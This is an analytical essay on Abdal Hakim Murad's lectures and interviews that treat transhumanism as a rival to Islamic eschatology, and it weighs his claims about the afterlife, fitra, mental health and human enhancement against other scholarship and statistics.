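# Abdal Hakim Murad's lectures on transhumanism as a rival to Islamic eschatology

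## The speaker, the talks and the two hopes they compare

Abdal Hakim Murad, who publishes his academic work as Timothy (T. J.) Winter, is a British Muslim theologian. He founded Cambridge Muslim College and lectures in Islamic studies at the University of Cambridge. In talks and interviews posted online, he compares transhumanist and Islamic hopes about death. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. In the Islamic hope, everyone dies, and God then raises the dead and judges them. A religion's teaching on such last things is its eschatology. The phrase "rival eschatology" is a summary of Murad's argument, not a quotation.

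The parts of that argument appear in different talks that Murad gave over more than a decade. He gave one lecture on transhumanism and touched on death, the mind and modern technology in several other talks. Some of these survive as transcripts, some as summaries and some only as announcements, so it matters a good deal which talk a claim comes from.

### Murad's work

Murad studied Arabic at Cambridge and Turkish and Persian in London, and also spent time at al-Azhar in Cairo, according to *Dr Tim Winter*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. He has lectured at Cambridge since 1997, according to the Muslim Charities Forum's *Sh Abdul Hakim Murad*, and he directs studies in theology at Wolfson College. The University of Cambridge lists his research interests as Sufism in the Ottoman learned institutions and relations between Muslims and Christians. Its list of his key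 publications ranges from the Trinity and the problem of evil to Muslim debates about animals, but includes nothing on transhumanism or AI. Anyone examining his case against transhumanism has to rely mainly on talks, often given to a general audience, rather than on an argument he revised for print.

Cambridge Muslim College opened in 2009. The Open University's *Cambridge Muslim College* describes it as independent of any political or sectarian affiliation, with a one-year diploma in Islamic studies and leadership, and part of its work is training imams for British mosques. The college's trustees page lists Murad as founder and chair of the board, but its announcement of one of his lectures called him founder and dean (Cambridge Muslim College, 2025).

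Murad's most relevant scholarly work is his translation of the last of the forty books in Abu Hamid al-Ghazali's *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, which is about dying and the afterlife. Al-Ghazali (1058–1111) was a jurist, theologian and Sufi, and the *Revival* is among the most widely read works of Muslim piety. Murad published the first English version of the book in 1989, and the Islamic Texts Society reissued it as *Al-Ghazali on the Remembrance of Death & the Afterlife* (2015). He also translated al-Ghazali on disciplining the soul, as Fons Vitae's *Timothy J Winter* notes. The two subjects are connected because al-Ghazali thought that regularly contemplating one's own death helps to purify the self. In his view mortality does people some good while they are still alive, whereas transhumanists generally count death as pure loss.

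### What each hope promises

The word "transhumanism" goes back to a 1957 essay by the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley. According to Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022), Huxley wrote of humanity transcending itself, but he had spiritual techniques in mind and did not mention machines. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, introduced the technological element in the 1960s when he proposed cryonics, the freezing of bodies until science could revive them. A movement took shape in California in the 1980s, and in 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Three of the movement's proposals matter here. Life extension would greatly lengthen human life by slowing, stopping or reversing ageing. Genetic enhancement would alter genes to raise human abilities above the normal range, rather than to cure illness. Mind uploading would transfer a person's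 mind to a computer, where it could continue after the body had failed.

Uploading depends on the strong premise that a mind consists of information and can therefore run on silicon as well as on brain tissue. Farman treats that premise as the core of transhumanism. Someone who rejects it has a reason to think that an uploaded "person" would be a copy, or nobody at all. That objection does not apply to life extension, because a person whose ageing had stopped would keep the body and brain they already had. But a body that does not age can still drown or catch fire, so even completely successful life extension would only postpone death.

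The Islamic teaching that the talks assume describes a sequence of events, which al-Ghazali's book follows in order. The first is death, which comes to everyone. According to the Qur'an, "every soul shall taste death" (3:185), and God grants no delay to a soul whose term has come (63:11). Muslim scholars have not usually read such verses as a case against medicine, because in the ordinary Sunni view a cure is one of the means by which God brings about the lifespan he has decreed.

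After death, two angels question the person in the grave about their Lord, religion and prophet. The person then waits, in comfort or torment, until the end of the world. This waiting state is called the *barzakh*, or barrier.

Then God raises the dead in bodily form. In the Qur'an (36:78–79), a sceptic asks who will give life to rotted bones, and the reply is that whoever made them the first time will do it. Al-Ghazali charged the Muslim Aristotelians with unbelief on three points, one of which was their view that only the soul survives. At the judgement God confronts each person with a record of their deeds and weighs those deeds in a balance. The Prophet intercedes for sinners. Hell and paradise follow, and the elect are granted the sight of God, which is beyond the pleasures of paradise.

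The Islamic and transhumanist hopes are both for a life free of decay, and Islam is closer to life extension than to uploading in the value it gives the body. The two hopes differ most over judgement. In the Islamic account, everyone must answer for the life they have had before they can reach unending life, and some people go to hell. Life extension and uploading involve no such judgement, so a cruel person could buy the treatment as easily as a kind one.

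*Immortality on Earth?* (2017), a paper published by the Yaqeen Institute, a Muslim research organisation, cites Qur'an 7:20, in which the devil tempts Adam towards the forbidden tree partly by promising immortality. A Muslim audience therefore hears the transhumanist offer with this story already in mind, though the verse does not settle whether longer lives are wrong.

### The talks

The organisers mentioned no technological theme for the earliest of the relevant talks. On 21 February 2014 Murad was due to speak at Magdalene College, Cambridge, on the spiritual afterlife in Islam. The talk was to open a week of events that the university's student Islamic Society ran for Muslims and non-Muslims. According to Talks.cam's *What happens next?* (2014), he would explain the purpose of this world by placing it in the context of the next, because the afterlife "can sometimes seem ill defined and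 distant". This announcement was written before the event, so it is evidence only of the talk's subject.

Four years later he appeared at a conference on "Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness", which Cambridge Muslim College (2018) held at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, on 15 and 16 September 2018. The John Templeton Foundation, which funds work on science and religion, supported it. The first day covered AI and the second covered consciousness. According to PhilEvents' *Science and Religion Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* (2018), the organisers invited papers on quantum theories of mind as well as scriptural arguments.

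Murad's welcome survives as a recording with an undated, machine-made transcript. *Conference Welcome Address* describes the event as the second in a series and gives its topic as artificial intelligence. Murad also says the college began work nine years earlier, and since it began in 2009, the address dates from 2018. The transcription software garbled many names, rendering Avicenna, the eleventh-century philosopher, as "epicenter". It also produced a summary that wrongly says the conference is about healing.

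Murad spent the first half of the address on why a Muslim college should host such a meeting. Medieval Cambridge, he said, owed part of its curriculum to Muslim philosophy and science. In the seventeenth century Ralph Cudworth, John Smith and Nathaniel Culverwell took an interest in a doctrine of the common soul that came from Averroes, the Muslim philosopher of twelfth-century Spain, or at least from how Europeans understood him. The college wanted to be useful in that way again. It was not a seminary and imposed no creed on its students or scholars. The weekend would centre on the science, with theology as commentary, and the college was "not venturing a set of solutions".

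In the second half, Murad explained why he thought no solution was available. Scientists and secular philosophers disagree about consciousness. Some side with Daniel Dennett, for whom thoughts are information-bearing events in the brain and nothing more, while others find that introspection gives them a kind of knowledge that brain events do not explain. Muslims disagree too. Commentators on the Qur'an never resolved how the spirit (*ruh*) relates to the self (*nafs*). Murad mentioned Avicenna's "flying man", a thought experiment about a person created all at once in empty space who senses nothing, not even his own limbs. Avicenna held that this person would still be aware that he existed, and concluded that the mind can be itself without the senses. Murad also brought up intention, which the Cambridge philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made central to the philosophy of mind and which a well-known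 saying of the Prophet makes the measure of every action. But he added that other Muslim thinkers doubt the reality of the self so strongly that they can seem almost Buddhist.

Murad did not attack transhumanism or mention the afterlife in the address. He was giving a host's few minutes of welcome, so these omissions prove little about what he believed in 2018. His remarks are still relevant to uploading, because that dispute depends on what a mind is, and he told his guests that on this question Muslims "never have spoken with one voice". An argument against uploading that relied on a single Islamic doctrine of the soul would need more than he was prepared to claim there.

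The next conference, "Mind & World for Humans & Machines", took place at Robinson College on 4 May 2019. Cambridge Muslim College's *Mind & World for Humans & Machines* (2019) linked the theme to renewed ambitions to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks, and to a world in which people and artificial agents increasingly share the same digital space. The speakers included Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI ethics, and one paper was on Avicenna and AI. Murad had the opening half-hour slot for a welcome and introduction, but the programme has no summary of it.

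The lecture on transhumanism is the hardest of the talks to trace, though it ought to be the most important. The Humble I's *Transhumanism, Homo Rapiens & Modern Muslimness*, a blog post of September 2021, quotes a sentence from a video lecture called "Transhumanism and Islam". IbnMaghrebi, who compiled a list of the 2018 conference talks, also included "Islam and Transhumanism" as material from outside the conference. These are very probably two titles for the same lecture, which existed by September 2021. Searches did not find the recording, its date, its venue or a transcript.

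The podcast episodes that Cambridge Muslim College (2019) released between the summer of 2016 and May 2019 include Murad's "Riding the Tiger of Modernity" but no lecture under either title. This is only weak evidence of a later date, because the feed also lacks the talks from the 2018 conference, so the college did not put everything there.

Murad's later interview with the podcast The Thinking Muslim fills in some missing parts of the argument. On 5 December 2024 he also took part in a public conversation about AI, social media and the place of tradition. KRI's *In Conversation with Shaykh Dr Abdal Hakim Murad* (2025) reports that he focused on how education could prepare the next generation for such changes.

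The most recent talk is "Thriving Amidst Existential Risks", his keynote to the Cambridge Forum, held at the Guildhall in Cambridge on 3 and 4 September 2025. The audience was new for him in this series. The organisers expected more than 300 people, including business leaders, policymakers, academics and charity workers, to discuss AI, insurance technology and sustainable development. Cambridge Muslim College's *highlights from cambridge forum 2025* (2025), a summary by his own institution and not a transcript, lists AGI as one of six symptoms of the present condition that he named.

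## How technology comes to replace religious hope

None of Murad's known talks sets out the replacement argument from start to finish. Most of it comes from The Thinking Muslim's *Is Modernity Destroying the Human Mind*, an undated podcast interview for Ramadan that he gave after the coronavirus pandemic began. Put in order, the steps are:

1. People need to believe that life has an ultimate meaning and continues after death (from the interview).
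2. Modernity took that belief away, and the loss helps to explain why many young people are distressed (from the interview).
3. Secular movements then promised a golden age on earth, in the future (from the interview, where Murad's example is Marxism).
4. Transhumanism makes the same kind of promise (an inference).

Nothing found so far shows Murad drawing this inference, though it is a natural one. The Humble I quotes the only known sentence from his lecture on transhumanism, which is about Muslims who will decline to engineer their children and does not mention surviving death. He may have made the comparison elsewhere in the lecture, or attacked transhumanism on other grounds.

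### Losing the afterlife

Murad explains the need for meaning in both theological and biological terms. He told the interviewer that people have believed in an unseen reality since the Upper Palaeolithic, and that the brain works properly when life resembles the one it evolved for. That life included ritual, fasting and pilgrimage, and religion was its "master signifier", which gave everything else meaning. He links religion to *fitra*, the disposition with which God creates human beings. He says modern people deliberately abandoned religion, expecting to be freer, and he calls the result "the collapse of a traditional metaphysical or eschatological framework". In his view, many young people now lack the hope that things ultimately matter, the sense that beauty means something, and the hope of life after death.

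The long history he appeals to is better evidence that people need religion than that they need an afterlife. He mentions Göbekli Tepe, a prehistoric site in Turkey much older than Stonehenge, as a sign that early people ordered their lives by ritual. But we can learn little from the stones about what their builders expected after death, and the Qur'an contains a counterexample. The pagans of seventh-century Mecca had many gods and rituals, yet in one verse (45:24) the deniers insist that there is only this life and that nothing but time destroys them. People could evidently live without hope of resurrection long before modernity, even if a Muslim may think they lived badly.

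Murad cautions that he meets many resilient, outward-looking young people. But he points to a doubling of antidepressant prescriptions in England and Wales as a sign of distress, and thinks the pandemic only exposed an existing malaise. In a later interview, *Islamic theology, Xenophobia, Faith and Anglo-Muslim Relations*, Murad (2023) blames the modern world for what the website that posted it calls "early-onset existential dread" among the young.

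Prescriptions are a rough measure of unhappiness, since they also rise when doctors diagnose more readily or patients stay on the drugs for longer. In the podcast, Murad also blames other things, including advertising that plays on envy, too little contact with nature, and phones that disturb sleep. He does not try to separate their effects from those of lost belief, and his remarks about the Gulf make this harder to do. Some Kuwaitis had told him that many young people there cannot get out of bed in the morning, and he called the mental health crisis "absolutely catastrophic". Yet most people in Kuwait are Muslims, for whom the resurrection is a basic article of faith. Murad attributes the crisis there to young people being torn between an Arab identity and a life centred on shopping.

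Murad could also answer by citing a neurological study by one of his students, which suggested that Western Muslims do not internalise what they profess to believe. Traversing Tradition's *Shaykh Abdal Hakim Murad on Riding the Tiger of Modernity* (2019) reports that he cited it in a lecture of about 2016. If the finding is right and also holds in Kuwait, professing belief in the afterlife may do little for anyone's peace of mind. The link between lost hope and distress could then still hold, but researchers could no longer test it simply by asking people what they believe.

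### A golden age in the future

According to Murad, Muslims have traditionally expected the world to get worse over time. He quotes the Prophet's saying that the best generation is his own, then the one that follows, then the one after that. Murad calls this decline "spiritual entropy". In this view, God sends a prophet and things improve for a while, but then people fall away and another prophet has to come. Muslims also hold that Muhammad was the last prophet, so no new revelation will interrupt the present decline, though many expect God to send the Mahdi, a rightly guided leader, and to return Jesus to earth near the end of time.

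Murad says that Marxists, as believers in progress, reversed Europe's old pessimism about history and put the golden age in the future. They supposed that something in the nature of matter would bring better structures, more equality and more happiness. He calls this "a secularized view of a millennium". The millennium is the thousand-year reign of Christ on earth that some Christians expect before the end of the world. In Murad's reading, Marxists still expected an earthly kingdom, but one without Christ.

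Murad had described the same pattern in nationalism in the 2016 lecture. Enlightenment thinkers replaced God with the human subject, and the nation-state replaced the old Christian order. Postmodern thinkers then attacked the human subject, and Traversing Tradition reports that Murad sees this as the reason European nations now have an identity crisis. In both cases, people relied on a substitute that failed them.

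Transhumanism would be a third case, and the interview contains a hint of how someone might move from Marxism to it. Murad says that after Marxism-Leninism failed, part of the left turned from global inequality to "rather narrow questions of the body itself", while remaining optimistic that people could solve them. He is talking about gender and sexuality, but a listener could easily extend the remark to transhumanists, who also hope for a better future through the body.

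The secular thinkers Murad cites against progress are Marxists who had lost their confidence. One of them, the German Jewish critic Walter Benjamin (1892–1940), wrote about an angel in a picture by Paul Klee. Murad describes the angel as walking backwards, an image of humanity, which sees only the past, has no idea of the future, and so keeps blundering. The passage in Benjamin's *On the Concept of History* (1940) is darker. His angel sees the past as a single growing heap of wreckage and would like to stay and wake the dead, but a storm from Paradise, which people call progress, drives him into the future.

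Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer belonged to the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who, as Murad puts it, remained Marxist but gave up the optimism. He finds Adorno "islamically quite interesting" because his idea of alienation resembles what Muslims have said about human sadness. He mentions Horkheimer only in passing. Their book *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) would help a critic of transhumanism more than anything Murad takes from them in the interview. They argued that people set out to master nature to free themselves from fear, but ended up dominating one another and their own inner nature. Redesigning the human body looks like an obvious next example.

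Murad says these thinkers' pessimism complements Islamic pessimism but hardly overlaps with it. Adorno, for example, was not waiting for a prophet. He and Horkheimer were also reacting to fascism and Stalinism, and political catastrophe is poor evidence about medicine. Global life expectancy more than doubled in the twentieth century. Murad partly concedes this progress when he says that modern people distanced themselves from nature to be safe from epidemics and toothache. He claims that souls and societies are declining, and a transhumanist could accept all of that while still expecting a cure for ageing.

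### AGI among the symptoms

In his September 2025 keynote, "Thriving Amidst Existential Risks", Murad brought AI into a similar diagnosis. The announcement from Cambridge Muslim College promised "practical and theoretical therapies in an age of anxiety", and the talk kept to the medical language. According to the summary that Cambridge Muslim College published afterwards, he named six symptoms of the present condition:

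- the "Biopause", a decline in how much people value human continuity
- the "Meaning Drought"
- "Nature Deficiency Syndrome"
- the threat of AGI
- the "Wojak Complex", a despair of the digital age (Wojak is a sad-faced cartoon man who appears in internet memes)
- fatalism and apathy

He answered each of them with reminders from scripture. He also discussed several of them in the podcast, including falling birth rates, the absence of meaning and "nature deficit disorder". The list includes AGI as a threat, but nothing in the college's summary suggests that he discussed it as something people hope will save them, so the keynote does not supply the missing step about transhumanism.

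Murad came nearest when he quoted Charles Upton, who writes that only God, and no human being, is "Lord of the worlds" and "Owner of the Day of Judgement". Upton says that only those who understand this can face "the human and trans-human evil of these latter days" without losing courage or hope. Both titles come from the opening chapter of the Qur'an, which Muslims recite in every formal prayer.

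Upton is an American poet, born in San Francisco in 1948, who knew Allen Ginsberg and other Beat writers and published two volumes of verse at 19. He spent several years in the New Age movement before joining a Sufi order in the late 1980s, according to World Wisdom's *Charles Upton*. He writes as a Traditionalist, a follower of the school of René Guénon, a French convert to Islam who thought the great religions share one metaphysical truth and the modern world has fallen away from it. *The System of Antichrist*, on Upton's website, describes his main work as partly a refutation of New Age doctrines and partly a comparison of end-time prophecies from eight religious traditions.

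For a writer on Antichrist, "trans-human evil" most naturally means evil from beyond the human world, such as that of demons. The phrase need not refer to transhumanists, although people at a technology conference could easily have heard it that way. Upton is a Traditionalist, and in *Perspectives on the End of Times* he says that Guénon and two other leading members of the school expected no millennium on earth, only a brief restoration before the present cycle ends. This view is close to Murad's objection to Marxism, but Murad does not take everything from the school. He began the 2016 lecture by mentioning the fascist connections of Julius Evola, Guénon's Italian counterpart, and he was more hopeful than Evola because Muslims everywhere still pray and fast.

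### What each hope offers

Even if transhumanism makes a promise like the religious one, ending ageing would not be enough to keep it, because anyone who faces a fixed yearly risk of death, however small, has zero chance of living for ever. In a hypothetical example that is not Murad's, a woman has stopped ageing completely, and her only risk is a 0.05% chance each year of a fatal accident, roughly the level in rich countries today. She would live 1 ÷ 0.0005 = 2,000 years on average. Her chance of surviving *n* years is 0.9995<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to one half after about 1,386 years and to 0.67% after 10,000.

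A transhumanist can answer that the risk could fall. If safer technology halved it every century, she would have roughly a 90% chance of never having the accident. But the halving would have to continue for ever, through wars and the death of the sun. Otherwise, ending ageing gives her a very long life but she still dies, and she will want to know what comes after death as much as anyone does now.

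Uploading is a bigger departure because it gives up the body, which God restores at the resurrection. Hava Tirosh-Samuelson (2012) reports in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of uploading, foresees "software-based humans" who live on the web and project bodies when they want them.

The objection that an upload would only be a copy can also be raised against the resurrection. If a body has rotted away and God makes it again, someone can ask why the new person is the one who died and not a replica. Al-Ghazali answered that the soul survives death and God returns it to a body, whether or not the matter is the same. Believers in uploading rely on the pattern of information, not a soul, to make the upload the same person. Murad's remarks on fasting suggest another reason to be unimpressed by uploading. Explaining in the podcast how fasting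 humbles people, he says that when they look honestly at the self they are so proud of, they find some "dusty old cobwebby memories", some reflexes, and habits of making excuses. An upload would preserve these memories and habits.

The gap is wider on justice. A future without ageing does nothing for a child who died in a medieval famine or for the victim of a murderer who was never caught. Horkheimer recognised this problem in a 1937 letter to Benjamin, where he wrote that past injustice is over, that the murdered are really dead, and that anyone who denies this must ultimately believe in a Last Judgement. Murad does not use the letter in the interview, though it is the strongest support he could have drawn from the Frankfurt School thinkers he cites.

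Some people in or near transhumanism have wanted to help the dead as well. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Russian Orthodox thinker, called on humanity to unite to resurrect them through science, and Kurzweil has speculated about using technology to bring back his father, according to Tirosh-Samuelson. Any such reconstruction would need traces of the person, and most of the dead have left none. Even if it worked for everyone, it would return a murder victim to life without holding the murderer to account. Human courts could try him, but they would need evidence, whereas in the Islamic account God already has the full record.

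God also does the saving in that account. People prepare by faith and conduct, but they cannot raise themselves. In transhumanism, people or the machines they build do all the saving. The Upton quotation bears most directly on this point, since in it the Day of Judgement belongs to God and to no human power.

### Whether a shared promise makes a rival

Tirosh-Samuelson, a professor of modern Judaism at Arizona State University, argued at length for a conclusion much like the missing step. She calls transhumanism a "secularist faith". Like the Western monotheisms, it has a strong interest in the last things, but its followers expect to bring them about "by human efforts alone". They seek transcendence through technology rather than through prayer, ritual and moral discipline. She also finds authoritative texts and charismatic leaders in the movement. Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism: A Religion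 Without Religion*, goes further and treats transhumanism as Christian ideology surviving in a secular and scientific form.

Neither scholar is defending Islam, which makes their agreement more useful to Murad's case. But if the religion underlying transhumanism is Christian, then transhumanism is mainly a substitute for a Christian hope. Murad's "millennium" is a Christian idea too. A substitute for another religion's eschatology could still tempt Muslims, but Murad's history of how Europe lost its faith would not explain why.

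The philosopher Karl Löwith made this kind of argument in *Meaning in History* (1949), where he argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the two have different structures. In eschatology an event breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect a process they can already see to continue. Blumenberg thought modern thinkers took over questions that theologians had left behind and answered them with their own ideas. By his reasoning, a researcher who extends the lives of mice and hopes to do the same for people would not have taken that hope from Christian eschatology.

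Tirosh-Samuelson concedes much of this. She separates the movement for enhancement in the present, which she calls "straightforwardly secular", from the hope of immortality in computers, which she thinks is full of religious themes. The replacement argument is much stronger against Kurzweil than against a biologist who works on ageing. Many transhumanists would deny that the argument applies even to them. Gregory Jordan, who wants his fellow transhumanists to embrace the religious label, still says that believing advanced technology to be possible and desirable is "quite different from fideistic certitude", meaning certainty that rests on faith alone. Researchers can test whether a treatment for ageing lengthens lives, and its supporters can give it up if it fails, but nobody can test the resurrection in this way.

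That is a good defence of particular treatments. It is a weaker defence of the broader expectation that some treatment will arrive in time, because a person can keep expecting this after any number of failed trials. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that Kurzweil and others who share his outlook call the spread of machine intelligence "inexorable". In this they are much closer to Murad's Marxists, who thought that matter itself worked in their favour.

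Even if hope in technology fully resembled religious hope, that would not show that the two compete. People pray for recovery and also take antibiotics, and the woman who expects to live 2,000 years can, without contradiction, also expect to be judged afterwards. The Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association. Some Muslim scholars, including Ghandour in *Beyond Muslim Concerns About Transhumanism* (2025), also see no basic conflict.

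The better case for rivalry is about what people pay attention to. In the book that Murad translated, al-Ghazali has a chapter on lengthy hopes, the habit of counting on many more years. He argues that someone who expects a long life keeps putting off repentance until death interrupts. A person who expected to live 2,000 years could put it off for far longer, without ever denying the Day of Judgement. On this view, technology could displace religious hope even in people who still hold the creed.

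Some transhumanists expect technology to compete directly with religion. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist who promotes immortality through computers, predicted that it "will put religions largely out of business", and he has tried to show with survey data that religious people are more critical of human enhancement. Because he favors the technology, his prediction is partly advocacy. The surveys are better evidence, but they measure believers' attitudes to enhancement and don't show that people who accept it stop believing.

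## Human nature, enhancement and the people who will refuse it

The second part of Murad's case is that God gave human beings a nature, and that people suffer when they live against it. This argument doesn't depend on transhumanism being a rival to religion. Murad explained it most fully in his interview with The Thinking Muslim, where he was talking about cities, phones and shopping, not genes. The argument is easy to extend to human enhancement, but the only known evidence that he did so himself is a sentence that a blogger quotes from his video lecture on transhumanism.

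### Milk and wine

The interviewer suggested that people are at one with their *fitra* when they acknowledge God. Murad thought this too narrow. He cited a story about the Prophet's Night Journey, in which an angel offers the Prophet a goblet of wine and a goblet of milk. The Prophet takes the milk, and the angel tells him that he has found the fitra. Murad mentioned a reading in which the wine stands for Christian communion, then gave another. Wine starts as grape juice, but fermentation has "denatured" it, and drunkenness diminishes the image of God in the drinker. Milk feeds people directly, as nature made it. So fitra, he said, is a matter of living in the way normal for human beings and is "not really doctrinal".

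Other scholars define fitra mainly by belief. In *Primordial Human Nature (fiṭra)*, Harvey gives its primary sense as an inbuilt capacity or inclination for devotion to God. Umar Faruq Abd-Allah, an American Muslim scholar whose teaching appears on SeekersGuidance, also calls inborn knowledge of God its main feature. In the version of the story that Harvey translates, Gabriel adds that the Prophet's community would have strayed if he had taken the wine, which sounds like a warning about losing the right religion. In another version the angel also offers honey, and Harvey connects the drinks with the rivers of paradise in Qur'an 47:15. One of those rivers is wine, which is awkward if wine represents spoiled nature, though the Qur'an says elsewhere that the wine of paradise does not intoxicate.

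Murad's wider sense of fitra has precedent in other sayings of the Prophet, which apply the word to bodily habits such as clipping the nails and trimming the moustache. But his claim that Muslims have generally understood fitra as a natural style of life is harder to defend. In *The Politics of Islamic Ethics*, von Doetinchem de Rande points out that the philosopher al-Farabi (d. 950) used the word in the plural, for dispositions that are better in some people than in others. On that usage, there would be no single fitra that an engineer could spoil. She also warns against appealing to a single Islamic concept of human nature.

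### A brain for an older world

Murad supports his reading with the claim from evolutionary biology that the human brain is adapted to the life of Stone Age hunter-gatherers. On the morning of the interview, a fox had run past his study window, and a student with him said it was the best thing she had seen all day. He thinks people react this way because they belong among wild things, and that the shops at Stansted airport cannot produce the same feeling. He does not attribute the problem to greed alone, since a forager in a berry bush could also eat too much.

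He also appeals to Freud, whom he presents as saying that modernity crushes the kind of life the psyche needs, so that mental health gets worse as physical health improves. In *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930), Freud did argue that civilisation makes people less happy, but his explanation was that every society makes its members curb their sexual and aggressive drives, and they turn the aggression on themselves as guilt. Religious law and a month of fasting are restraints of this kind. Freud also thought religion a mass delusion, which makes him an odd authority for Murad, who recommends prayer. And he was astonished that anyone wanted to return to primitive conditions, since everything that protects people from suffering belongs to civilisation. Another passage in the same book would have supported Murad better. Freud wrote that tools and machines have made man "a kind of prosthetic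 God", but that these artificial organs have not grown on to him and still give him trouble. He expected people to become more godlike in future and saw no sign that this was making them happy.

Murad is more cautious than Freud about where this leads. He says that humans are a versatile species, and that perhaps the biggest question today is whether the brain can keep adapting to an "increasingly weird" life or will at some point start to fail. He says he doesn't know. In *Travelling Home Tea Over Books*, the recording of a book event on 11 September 2021, he had also called the limits unknown, but added that epidemics of allergies and anxiety suggest we are "getting near our limits".

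Allergies are his best example. The Amish and the Hutterites are American farming communities with similar ancestry, but the Amish farm with horses and the Hutterites use industrial machinery. About 5% of Amish schoolchildren have asthma, compared with about 21% of Hutterite children. Stein and colleagues (2016) linked the difference to microbes in Amish house dust, and the dust also protected mice in the laboratory. An older way of life does keep children healthier in this case, but the finding concerns the immune system and does not show that the brain has similar limits.

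A transhumanist can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. If human bodies and brains do not fit the modern world, people could change them so that they do. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg argued in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) that enhancement is most promising where evolution prepared people for conditions that no longer exist. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu used the same premise in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) to argue for research into improving people's moral dispositions by biological means. Besides pointing to the mismatch, Murad therefore has to say that the older nature is good and that people should keep it. He gets this from theology, because evolution only explains how the brain came to be as it is.

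Murad saw the metaverse, a shared virtual world that people would enter through headsets, as the next step away from nature, and he predicted stranger behaviour and more broken relationships there. His college, Cambridge Muslim College, had already described a virtual world "better suited to the capacities of machines than humans" when it announced the 2019 conference that he opened. So far most people have stayed out of the metaverse. Horizon Worlds, the main attempt by Facebook's parent company Meta, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022, according to company documents that the *Wall Street Journal* obtained. Murad had said he could see no force in the culture strong enough to set limits on modernity, but in this case people weren't interested, even though many kept using their phones.

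### Pills, births and testosterone

Murad's claim that antidepressant prescriptions doubled is correct for a recent decade. The health service in England dispensed about 36 million antidepressant items in 2008 and 71 million in 2018. But much of the growth, at least in an earlier period, came from longer treatment. Moore and colleagues (2009) found that in British general practice the average patient on these drugs received 2.8 prescriptions a year in 1993 and 5.6 in 2004.

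England's Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey is a better guide, because it uses a random sample of people, who report their symptoms whether or not they have seen a doctor. Among people aged 16 to 24, the share with a common condition such as depression or anxiety was 17.5% in 2007, 18.9% in 2014 and 25.8% in 2023–24. So Murad is right that more young people are unwell. But the timing is a problem for his explanation, since most of the rise came after 2014, when the English had already been living in industrial cities for well over a century. He could reply that people can approach a limit for a long time before they reach it, but he would still have to explain what pushed them over it in those years. Smartphones are the obvious candidate, but researchers disagree about how much harm they do, and blaming them would support a much narrower argument than one against modernity.

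Birth rates are also falling, as Murad says. In England and Wales the rate fell from 1.94 children per woman in 2010 to 1.41 in 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics. He lists this among the "aspects of human functionality" that are collapsing, but a birth rate depends on what people choose as well as what their bodies can do. Iranian women averaged more than six children each in the early 1980s and about two by the early 2000s, under an Islamic government that came to promote contraception. Israel is as urban and technological as Britain, and its rate is nearly three.

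The evidence on testosterone is mixed. Travison and colleagues (2007) found that levels in Boston-area men of the same age fell by about 1% a year between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, and that changes in health and weight explained only part of the decline. Andersson and colleagues (2007) also found a decline in Denmark, but it was no longer statistically significant once they adjusted for men's increased weight. "Collapse" is too strong for either result. Weight gain would fit Murad's general picture of an unnatural life, but neither team tested whether distance from nature was the cause.

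### The prediction

In his lecture on transhumanism, as quoted in The Humble I, Murad suspects that most Muslims "will not engineer their children" to produce "a generation of superhumans", and that the enhanced will look at them with "amazement and Islamophobic contempt". This prediction can come true only if the engineering works, Muslims can get it, most of them turn it down, and other people despise them for doing so.

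Embryo selection was nowhere near producing superhuman children in 2019, when Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic predictors then available would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better predictors would increase that gain, and editing many genes at once might increase it much further. Cost and access also affect who uses the technology. If a couple in rural Bangladesh have no clinic within reach, their unengineered child is not evidence that they refused anything. A fair test of whether Muslims refuse enhancement would compare Muslims in London or Dubai with non-Muslim neighbours on the same income.

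Murad has some reason to expect refusal, since people who already fast for a month and avoid forbidden foods have practice in saying no. In the second half of the podcast he describes the five daily prayers as a "milk diet" in a processed world, because their times follow the sun, and the Prophet's way of life as a "hazmat suit" against its poisons. A Muslim crossing Stansted Airport is also wondering where the prayer room is. Mosques are full in Ramadan, he says, while people at a Christian radio station he had just spoken to could hardly believe that anyone still did anything so demanding.

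But there are reasons for doubt in the same interview. Murad says that elites in the desert countries behave like children, wanting the world's biggest clock and its tallest skyscraper, and that young Muslims are as addicted to scrolling and pornography as anyone else. He complains that Muslims in Britain built schools to teach the outward rules but did not bring over the Sufi lodges where people used to work on their intentions. He also does not want Muslims to withdraw from society. The Prophet married, traded and took part in public life, and Murad says that Muslims reach heaven by going through the world and not around it. Muslims who live like this will meet enhancement at school and at work. Parents who object to it in principle may find it hard to keep refusing once their neighbours' enhanced children start taking the university places.

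Surveys suggest that most people would refuse at present, whatever their religion. A Pew Research Center poll published in 2020 covered twenty countries, including Malaysia. In the median country, 70% thought it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to treat a serious disease present at birth, but only 14% approved of doing it to make the baby more intelligent. India was the main exception, with a majority in favour of editing for intelligence. Pew also interviewed 24 Muslims in Malaysia and Singapore, who mostly accepted gene editing as a cure but disliked it as a way of choosing a child's traits. That is too few people to show what nearly two billion Muslims would do, and opinions change once a treatment exists. Many Muslims, for example, began using IVF soon after it became available, on the condition that the sperm and egg came from a married couple.

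If most non-Muslims also refused, the enhanced would have no special reason to look down on Muslims, so the prediction holds only if nearly everyone else has changed their minds. Even then, contempt for the unenhanced need not be Islamophobic. Researchers could test this now by describing parents who refuse a treatment for their child, varying only the parents' religion, and asking people what they think of them. Hostility is more plausible when the refusal affects children, because people tend to judge parents who refuse a vaccine for a child more harshly than adults who refuse one for themselves.

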